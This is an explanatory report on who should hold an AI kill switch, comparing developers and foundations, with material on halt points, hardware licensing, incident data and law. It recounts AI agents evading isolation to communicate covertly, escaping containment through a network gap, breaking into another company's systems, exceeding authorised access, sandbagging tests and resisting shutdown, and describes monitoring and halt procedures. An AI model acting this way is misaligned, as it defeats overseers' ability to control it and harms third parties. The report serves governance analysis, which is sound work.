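# Who should hold an AI kill switch: companies, foundations, trusts, governments, councils and independent custodians compared

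## What an AI kill switch is and what holding one involves

An AI kill switch is any technical and legal arrangement that lets someone halt an advanced AI system or a whole class of them. The idea entered mainstream politics in 2026, when two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. In September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, floated making such switches mandatory. Much of the public argument has been about whether a kill switch can work, but someone also has to hold it. The holder could be the company that built the system, a charitable foundation, a trust, a government, a council of states, or an independent body set up for the purpose.

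The key is whatever operates the switch. It may be a cryptographic secret, a physical control such as a breaker, or a legal right that others must honor. A custodian is a person or body that holds the key on behalf of others.

Shutting down one AI system in a known building is technically easy. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who compares a local shutdown to unplugging a cable and calls a worldwide one "an almost impossible thing to do". Most of the difficulty lies between those two cases.

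### Where a system can be halted

A modern AI system consists of a trained model, which is in effect a very large file of numbers (its weights), and the ordinary software around it. This distinction matters most for agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act on the world as they go. When an agent sends an email, the model only outputs a request, and a conventional program with the right passwords does the sending. In *The Law of Stop*, a long legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) concludes that revoking a password or closing an account will therefore stop the program, whatever the model produces.

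Halting an agent therefore means choosing where to interrupt it. Perez counts at least six possible points, and different parties control them. In this table, the deployer is the firm or person that puts the system to use.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Ends new output | Instructions the model has already issued |
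| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may retry, or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | Ends the program | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Developer | The model stops answering | The program, with its requests under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processing | Existing export rules govern who buys chips, not what they run |
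| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Ends everything on site | Effects elsewhere; the logs may be lost |

No single site can halt an AI system completely. A developer can cut off service to all its customers at once and still leave a payment order waiting in a bank's queue. None of the six cuts reverses a message already sent or a record already changed.

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, warns in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that as institutions build AI into their daily work, cutting off computing power will also stop legitimate functions. This is one reason engineers have looked for gentler controls. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) treats a full-chip kill switch as too drastic for many threats and proposes chips that normally run at full speed but can be slowed on demand.

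All six sites depend on somebody knowing where the system is running and controlling the equipment. That fails when the weights are copied, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's key does nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same limit. Its "full shutdown" covered a model and its derivatives only to the extent that the developer controlled them.

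Even a legal order cannot guarantee that a model is deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. An outsider cannot easily confirm that a model is gone, as Perez notes, so the order relied on the company's own sworn statement. Self-spreading copies would be harder to stop. Papernot imagines an AI-driven computer worm that defenders would have to interrupt on every infected device at the same time.

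A kill switch works only on systems that someone still controls. A switch built into the chips is a partial exception, because a copy outside anyone's control still needs chips to run on.

### A switch to press and a permission to renew

An "off" command won't work on chips in hostile or unknown hands, because there is no reliable way to signal a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) addresses this problem by proposing chips that need a signal to keep working, rather than one to shut down. Thousands of small circuits are spread across the chip, and each controls whether the chip can perform some simple operation it needs to function. To keep working, each circuit goes through the following steps:

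1. It generates a random number that it will use only once, and sends it out to an authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs that number with a private key and returns the signature, which serves as a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into it. If the two match, it adds a fixed amount to a stored allowance.
4. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

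An old licence is useless because it was issued for an earlier number. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about half a per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

This is a case of renewable authorisation, in which a system stops unless its permission to run is regularly renewed. The principle does not depend on special hardware. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for example, want every AI agent inside an organisation to have a named owner and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless somebody renews it.

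The length of the licence determines both how long a dangerous system can keep running after the holder decides to stop it and how long a safe one can keep running if its link to the authoriser fails. Petrie suggests a licence that lasts days, to leave time to repair the link. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that must take a firmware update at an adjustable interval, for instance every three months, or stop working. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall a signal that arrives every minute. If the holder withholds permission, chips on a one-minute licence stop almost at once, while chips on a three-day licence may run for up to three more days. But an accidental two-minute outage would also stop every chip on the one-minute licence.

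Renewal also greatly changes the holder's power. If the holder must press a switch to stop the system, it keeps running when they do nothing, whether they are asleep, frightened or bribed. Under renewable authorisation, the system stops unless the holder signs, so they can halt it without issuing or defending an order. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through signed licences, accordingly places governing authority in the signing key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have the authority weigh current risk, legal status and safety compliance at each renewal. Those grounds are broad, and an owner in political trouble would have reason to worry about the review of legal status.

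Losing the key to a switch that must be pressed leaves the world with one safeguard fewer, whereas an attacker who destroys every copy of Petrie's signing key makes the chips permanently unusable. A thief who copies that key can issue unlimited licences. The allowance resets to zero whenever a chip powers on, so a halted chip needs a fresh licence before it can do anything. Whoever signs licences therefore decides on restarts as well as stops. Petrie does not settle who that should be, but mentions domestic regulators and countries joined in an international agreement as options.

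*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. New chips take years to design and longer to displace old ones, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that data-centre chips already in circulation will keep running outside any such regime for a substantial period. For some time, therefore, most kill switches that anyone can hold will be ones the holder must press to shut a system down.

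### Ability, authority, duty, evidence and restart

Perez's central claim is that stopping an AI is an institutional practice, and that people who talk about kill switches tend to describe only the device. *The Law of Stop* breaks the practice into four dimensions. "Technical affordances" are what someone can physically interrupt, where, how fast and with what side effects. "Interruption authority" is who may order the stop, and over whose objection. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that is enough to justify it. "Epistemic standing" is whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists, such as an engineer's, a regulator's or any bystander's.

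The second of these is stop authority, the recognised right to order a halt. Whoever holds it may be unable to carry out the halt. A regulator, for example, may have no access to the servers. A cloud company has that access but no right to interfere with a customer's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish the capacity to build, the capacity to check and the authority to stop, and find no structure connecting the three in frontier AI.

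A duty to use a switch is separate from the right to use it. On 27 February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him and a marked stop button, although the danger was in plain view and anyone was entitled to press the button. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show that even the simplest switch fails when nobody thinks the decision is theirs. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to push the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. A formal duty does not guarantee action either. Pilots are required to abandon unstable landing approaches, but they do so in about 3 per cent of cases.

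The best-known AI provision on stopping a system mainly requires that someone be able to stop it. Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category the Act defines by use. It requires that the people assigned to oversee such a system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this capability, and the deployer must assign the overseer. Perez points out that the provision does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the stop fails or was a mistake. No public authority has any power over the button. Article 26(5) separately obliges deployers to suspend their own use when they have reason to consider that the system presents a risk, but they must judge that largely by the provider's instructions.

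The Act also does not define a "safe state". The omission could matter because shutting a system down can make it less safe. In July 2013 a crew parked a train of crude oil overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and forty-seven people died.

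Restart authority is the recognised right to let a halted system run again, and it is the most neglected element in AI laws. A holder who can stop a system but has no say over restarts may soon see the halt reversed, while one who controls both can turn a pause into a permanent ban without announcing it. Aviation has a well-developed version of this authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 on preliminary evidence, days after a second fatal crash and before any finding of cause. The order set no end date, so the fleet stayed grounded until someone proved that the danger was gone. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

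### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how AI systems are stopped in practice, using the May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Of its 1,480 incidents, Perez used 80 to develop the coding scheme and had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 separately. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Where they disagreed, Perez either decided personally or applied rules fixed before the full set of disagreements was resolved. Screening out the 187 incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

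In 972 of those, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private institution's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

The device people picture as a "kill switch" comes last. Institutions made the other 209 stops, which is decent evidence that who holds the switch matters in practice.

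Not all of the 80 per cent of incidents coded "no stop" were failures to stop something that should have been stopped. The coding rules do not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so a fatal car crash that was over in seconds is recorded as "no stop". The database is also a list of things that went wrong, so a quiet, successful halt that averted the harm is less likely to appear in it.

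Among the 972, Perez classed 340 as cases where a stop was available and nobody used it, and 632 as cases where a stop was possible but absent. Of the 632, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked technology. This split is probably the study's weakest result. A coding rule assigned harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, to the legal side, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Perez reports that reclassifying the 78 cases settled by one related tie-breaking rule would lower the legal share from 80 per cent to as little as 68. The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60 per cent. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Perez also re-read 24 deliberately difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the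 coding in five.

The result reverses for agents. Of the 35 incidents in which an autonomous system could not be stopped, 30 lacked the technology to stop it and 5 lacked the authority. Most of the 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. A system resisted its own shutdown in two incidents in the whole set. The snapshot also predates the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems. The record therefore contains a good deal of evidence about how institutions have dealt with chatbots, deepfakes and driverless cars, but not much about the systems for which people now propose kill switches.

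### What the law now provides

Perez's companion survey covers forty governance instruments: statutes and regulations from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, along with international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. The survey is not exhaustive and leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate older activities that now involve AI. It includes some enacted laws that are not yet in force.

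Seven of the forty contain some kind of binding stopping requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Some of these require stopping only in a loose sense. The Californian provision requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

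Only the European, Vietnamese and older Korean laws address systems in operation. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This gives dozens of officials the power to make a request without designating one of them to hold the switch. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete. It requires developers and providers to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident where necessary, and lets the competent agencies require them to do so. None of the forty covers the servers, the chips, the power supply or who may authorise a return to service. Anyone who takes on a kill switch today will mostly rely on ownership, contracts or public powers that legislators wrote for other purposes.

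### Two kinds of error and the holder's ties

A holder can fail by not halting a system that should be halted, which is a missed stop, or by ordering a halt that is mistaken, abusive or disproportionate, which is a wrongful stop. Both have long histories outside AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concern about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The opposite problem arose after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, when the US government suspended all deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the suspension as indiscriminate, and the government issued another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

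A wrongful stop can happen even when the kill switch has a good holder. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

A rule that lets one person halt an AI system on a suspicion will prevent some disasters but also permit some sabotage. Requiring a quorum, meaning a minimum number of key-holders who must agree, makes sabotage harder but will allow some disasters that one person could have stopped. The right rule depends on whether a wrongful shutdown or a missed one is worse, and which is easier to repair. The answers differ between a customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to a power grid.

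Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Both the explanation and the consequences are necessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the duty to explain answerability, and warn that if a record of who decided what can change nothing, the name on it "is decoration". They want reviewers to judge the decision rather than the outcome, so that a holder who made a reasonable call on the evidence available is not punished for bad luck.

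Capture occurs when a custodian comes to serve the interests of those it should check, or of whoever funds, appoints or threatens it. This can happen without corruption. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took millions in fees from Enron and approved its accounts, and neither firm survived. Rosenbacke and colleagues test for capture by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Independence protects against capture, but it has several parts. When a software failure could endanger astronauts, NASA has a separate team with its own managers and budget check the code, reasoning that independence in any one respect is not enough.

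A kill switch holder is hard to make both accountable and independent, because anyone who can punish it for a bad decision can usually also threaten it over a good one. A holder that answers to nobody cannot be captured in this way, but nobody can correct it either. No arrangement avoids this problem completely, but arrangements can differ in who has power over the holder and whether they can use that power before a decision or only afterwards.

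Comparing holders therefore means asking the same questions of each. Who appoints it, who pays it and who can dismiss it? What can it observe directly, and what must it take on trust from the company whose system it may have to stop? How long could it take to act at worst, and who can overrule it? Who can sue it, and for which errors? If only the owner of a halted system can sue, the holder always has a reason to leave a system running when it should stop it.

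### Three test cases

Good answers on paper may still fail under pressure, and different pressures find different faults. Three situations separate the candidate holders fairly well.

In the fast incident, agents begin to spread at night across machines belonging to several firms, and within minutes they reach systems their operators never meant them to touch. The evidence is reasonably clear. The holder needs somebody awake who has the right to act alone and whose command reaches more than one of the six sites. A licence with two days left to run would expire too late to help, and the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from two to fifteen days, are also too slow. The holder also has to prove its identity quickly, or the operators may reasonably refuse to comply.

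The holder of a kill switch may face a doubt that develops slowly and is expensive to act on. For example, tests might suggest that a model worth billions may be concealing what it can do, while some of the company's engineers disagree and hospitals and banks already depend on it. More time may not settle the question, because a model can deliberately underperform when tested. Researchers have trained one to hide an ability until it receives a password. Even signs that a model has not disguised can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until July. The holder must decide whether to impose a certain and enormous loss because of a possible danger. A holder that earns its income from the model, or gets all its information from the developer, will probably fail to stop the model when it should,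 and that decision will look prudent at the time.

In the case of a political order, those in power want a disfavoured developer shut down, but they will justify the demand on grounds of safety or national security, perhaps with classified evidence. When the US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, officials disclosed no specific national-security finding, and outsiders had little to judge the order by. A good holder here can refuse and survive having refused. Speed, so valuable in the fast incident, becomes a danger because a key that works in minutes can be used before any court can sit. Under renewable authorisation, those in power could bring about a halt just by persuading the holder not to sign.

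## The company that built the system as holder

Developers hold most of the kill switches that work today, because they control the servers that run their models. In the United States, nobody else has a clear right to make them use those switches. Perez finds that there is no federal regime for stopping AI, and that state laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to interrupt a system. Firms that build agents on someone else's model have much less control. Goryachev points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026) that their authority extends only to their own integration.

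### How OpenAI halts its own models

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of its procedure. It did so after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 and members of Congress demanded an explanation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, describes the company's reply of 2 September. A post from two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), sets out the steps:

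1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine what the agent did and whatever reasoning it left behind.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity surfacing.
3. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
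4. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step favours stopping, since staff don't have to prove that anything is wrong. But the two half-hours can add up to an hour, and Goryachev notes that the time to verify an alert is separate from the time to stop the agent.

A real incident tested the procedure on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's headline, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and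 its kill switch* (2026), attributes a failure to the kill switch itself.

OpenAI has since built a central system for its research servers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because the servers keep a temporary copy of each job's permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function into an individual program. Output also stops if Control Room breaks down, which makes the system a software form of renewable authorisation with the developer as the authoriser.

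The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to order a halt. OpenAI has automated that decision for one case. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI told Congress that its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would remove the tired engineer from the decision, but OpenAI would still choose the conditions that trigger a halt and could change them.

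Statements from other developers are mostly about how a model should behave. Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct in September under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of both rules but observe that neither settles who holds the switch or who decides to use it. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has supported slower development in principle, but that doesn't settle those questions either. Anthropic also replied to Congress, but Rep. Greg Casar complains in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that the company did not address how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

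### What the developer knows and what it stands to lose

The developer knows the system best. It can read a model's internal activity, compare the model with earlier versions and ask the people who designed the training. That knowledge allows narrower stops. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused every frontier-model job on its research clusters that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed them one at a time to decide which could safely resume. An outsider without that knowledge would probably have had to halt everything or nothing.

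Developers may also notice dangers that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, saw failures its existing evaluations had missed, and withdrew access. It restored limited access after turning those failures into new tests. A regulator working from the old tests would have had no grounds to withdraw access.

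The developer also has the most to lose from a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company with those bills needs to keep its models running. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argues that competition also gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally.

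Inside the company, the people most likely to see a problem usually depend on the people they would have to overrule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that in October twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI over fired safety researchers and asked it to protect whistleblowers. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this dependence with Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

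### From May to July 2026

The July incident tests both sides of this argument because OpenAI had the access it needed throughout. Most of the dates below come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
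|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began exchanging messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI meant to isolate them | A team noticed that month but did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Continued activity that looked suspicious | Responders linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping "was not required" |
| 4 July | Crashed an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board |
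| 7 July | Found another way to communicate | Resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| Later in July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Did not realise that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 joined the attack, which lasted a weekend. Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Perez says OpenAI traced it to them four days later, while Not For Private Gain says the company took a week to realise.

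The developer was better placed than others to know what its models were doing, but it made little use of that advantage. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had closely monitored only the workloads it considered riskiest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close tabs on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". Anthropic had also missed incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

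The advice of 27 June is harder to excuse, since the responders had by then connected the activity to a particular evaluation. Nothing public shows that revenue or rivalry influenced them. They may have grown used to such behaviour; one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A company that has stopped noticing warnings is a dangerous holder of a kill switch, even if it has no commercial motive for ignoring them.

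The restart on 7 July is at least as strong evidence against the company as holder. Three days after its agents had crashed a server, OpenAI patched the server and restarted the evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the board's safety committee was involved. An outside holder of restart authority might have made the same mistake, but OpenAI would have had to explain to it why the patch was enough.

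### Pauses that OpenAI chose

OpenAI's conduct after July is the best evidence that a company can halt its own work. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

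OpenAI reported that these pauses brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic, its main competitor, did not join in and saw no need to pause, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

The August pause is the more impressive of the two, because OpenAI acted partly on preliminary evidence about what Astra might be able to do. But it came after a break-in that had already embarrassed the company. OpenAI also decided how much to pause and when to resume, and it restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked for a pause until independent oversight existed, a condition OpenAI had not set for itself.

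During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for restarts in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, developers would have to justify the decision in structured safety documentation. But the company concedes that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and a developer that approves its own documentation is still judging its own work.

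### Why no company wants to slow alone

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. He proposed shared checkpoints based on what those models can do, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access comparable to employees'. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same access commitment, and Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the proposal.

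The essay's reasoning rests on a coordination problem. Two developers might both prefer a slower race, but if only one pauses, it loses its position and the other still develops the dangerous capability. Each therefore keeps going, although both might accept a pause that bound them both. Rosenbacke and colleagues extend the problem to countries. They report that Amodei thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow, and that he considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

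This argument is much stronger for slowing development than for stopping an incident. If OpenAI halts an agent that is attacking Hugging Face, the attack ends whether or not any competitor does the same, and an hour's interruption barely affects OpenAI's competitive position. No developer needed its rivals' agreement to act on 27 June. The coordination problem becomes serious when a halt lasts for months or applies to a whole line of research. OpenAI's pauses are consistent with this, since the company stopped alone for a few weeks and has not tried anything longer.

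### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators would at least make it harder for a company to overlook its own warnings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives some idea of what they can do. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days after the July incident. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted. Perez observes that their report and OpenAI's technical report replaced the company's initial account, in which a single system had strayed.

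A permanent evaluator might have read the advice of 27 June on the day the responders gave it. The evaluator could have disputed it, taken it to senior managers or perhaps published a warning, but could not have stopped the evaluation. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything", and they propose a supervisor with the power to do so.

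Evaluators who enter by invitation also depend on the company for what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to release logs that members of Congress had asked for, and a developer that refuses members of Congress could presumably refuse an evaluator. Evaluators can still put some pressure on a company by threatening to publish what they find, particularly if it is seeking investors, but this works best when the danger develops slowly enough for people to read about it.

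### Rules the holder can rewrite

A company could bind itself in advance by publishing the conditions under which it will stop. OpenAI did this in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's S.B. 53 and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Not For Private Gain compares the two frameworks and finds the newer one weaker.

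| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | No equivalent role |
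| Models in internal use | Covered | Mostly outside its scope |
| Penalty under S.B. 53 for a breach | No | Yes |

OpenAI says that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that the older one remains the foundation and goes beyond what the law requires. That fairly answers any suggestion that it has abandoned the older framework. But the promise to stop development, which matters most for a kill switch, is in that older framework, which carries no legal penalty. The enforceable framework largely leaves out internal evaluation, which the July agents were undergoing.

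Astra showed how much discretion this leaves the company. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will update the document before any model becomes Critical, so that the necessary safeguards are already specified. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI reached its judgement on Astra first, devised safeguards as it went, and restarted its largest run without having updated the framework. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to reflect what it had learned. The revision may well be an improvement, but a rule does little to constrain a company that writes it, decides whether a model has triggered it and can amend it afterwards.

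### Liability

Courts can hold the company to rules it cannot rewrite. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

A developer that halts its own model by mistake immediately loses revenue and annoys customers. When it fails to halt a dangerous one, much of the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face. Companies therefore have more reason to avoid wrongful stops than missed ones. Liability corrects some of this imbalance by making the developer pay for harm to others, and it does not require a judge to understand the model in advance.

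However, if a case depends on what a company could have foreseen, its internal warnings become evidence against it. A careful developer might therefore act on warnings sooner, but a cynical one might record fewer of them. Damages are also paid long after the event, and they can't fully compensate for a harm that costs more than the company can pay.

### The three test cases

In the fast incident, the developer can stop the agents faster than any other holder, provided that they still depend on models running on its servers. One command there could cut off agents that have spread across several firms. The main weakness is that the developer may be slow to recognize the incident. OpenAI's targets allow an hour before a pause, and in September its staff took longer. In July the victim could not ask OpenAI to stop the attack, because it did not know whose agents they were. A developer with good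 monitoring and an automatic halt would do well, but it also needs to respond when outsiders contact it.

When it is unclear whether a system is safe and stopping it would be expensive, the developer has the best evidence and the strongest reason to interpret it in the system's favour. OpenAI's August pause counts against the prediction that a company will always carry on. It probably shows that a developer will stop for a short time when the doubt is new and people are watching. The decision is harder some weeks later, if the tests are still ambiguous, the company needs the revenue and a rival has released something better. Nothing in OpenAI's procedures would prevent it from deciding then that the evidence was good enough.

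Companies are also poorly placed to resist a political order. They can object in public and go to court, but Anthropic withdrew two models in response to a June 2026 order before contesting it. OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request the same month, also under protest, although Perez finds that the request rested on voluntary agreements. Large developers want government contracts and need permission to export, so officials have several ways to hurt one that refuses. Officials also need to pressure only one firm to take a model away from all its customers.

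## A charitable foundation as holder

A foundation is a legal body with a purpose and a board but no owners, so nobody can sell it or take its profits. A founder hands over money or property together with a written purpose, and the assets then belong to the foundation. A developer's main handicap as holder of a kill switch is that its shareholders would lose money from a halt. A foundation has no shareholders of its own to lose money this way, but it also has none to dismiss a board that neglects its job, so the law gives a public official or authority the task of enforcing the purpose.

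### Who supervises a body without owners

| | US charity | Swiss foundation | Danish enterprise foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | State attorney general; the federal tax authority can also withdraw tax exemption | A federal, cantonal or communal authority, depending on the foundation's reach | Danish Business Authority |
| Strongest remedy | Suing the directors and asking a court to remove them | Removing board members | Removing board members |
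| Owning a company | Private foundations can generally keep no more than 20 per cent of the voting stock; public charities have no such cap | Allowed | The reason the form exists |

Swiss and Danish supervisors are administrators who receive a foundation's accounts every year and can issue orders themselves, while American attorneys general, usually elected politicians with many other duties, have to go to court. Since 2024 Swiss law has listed who may complain to the supervisory authority, including founders, donors, beneficiaries and former board members with a legitimate interest.

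All of these supervisors mainly check whether a board has kept to its purpose and the law, and they rarely substitute their own judgement for the board's. Directors would be in serious trouble for taking bribes to keep a model running, but probably not for studying the evidence and wrongly deciding that the model was safe.

### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

The best evidence on whether a body without owners can control a large company comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the biggest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied such companies since the 1990s. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and his colleagues found that foundation-controlled companies survive longer than other Danish firms, borrow less and replace their managers less often. Earlier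 studies had found them about as profitable as comparable firms, which surprised economists who expected managers without owners to become lazy.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen looked for an explanation in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), using data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how far each foundation stood apart from its company's management. The companies performed better where the distance was greater, perhaps because a separate board sees the business roughly as an outside investor would. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns profit. None of this research shows that a foundation will stop a profitable product because it might be dangerous.

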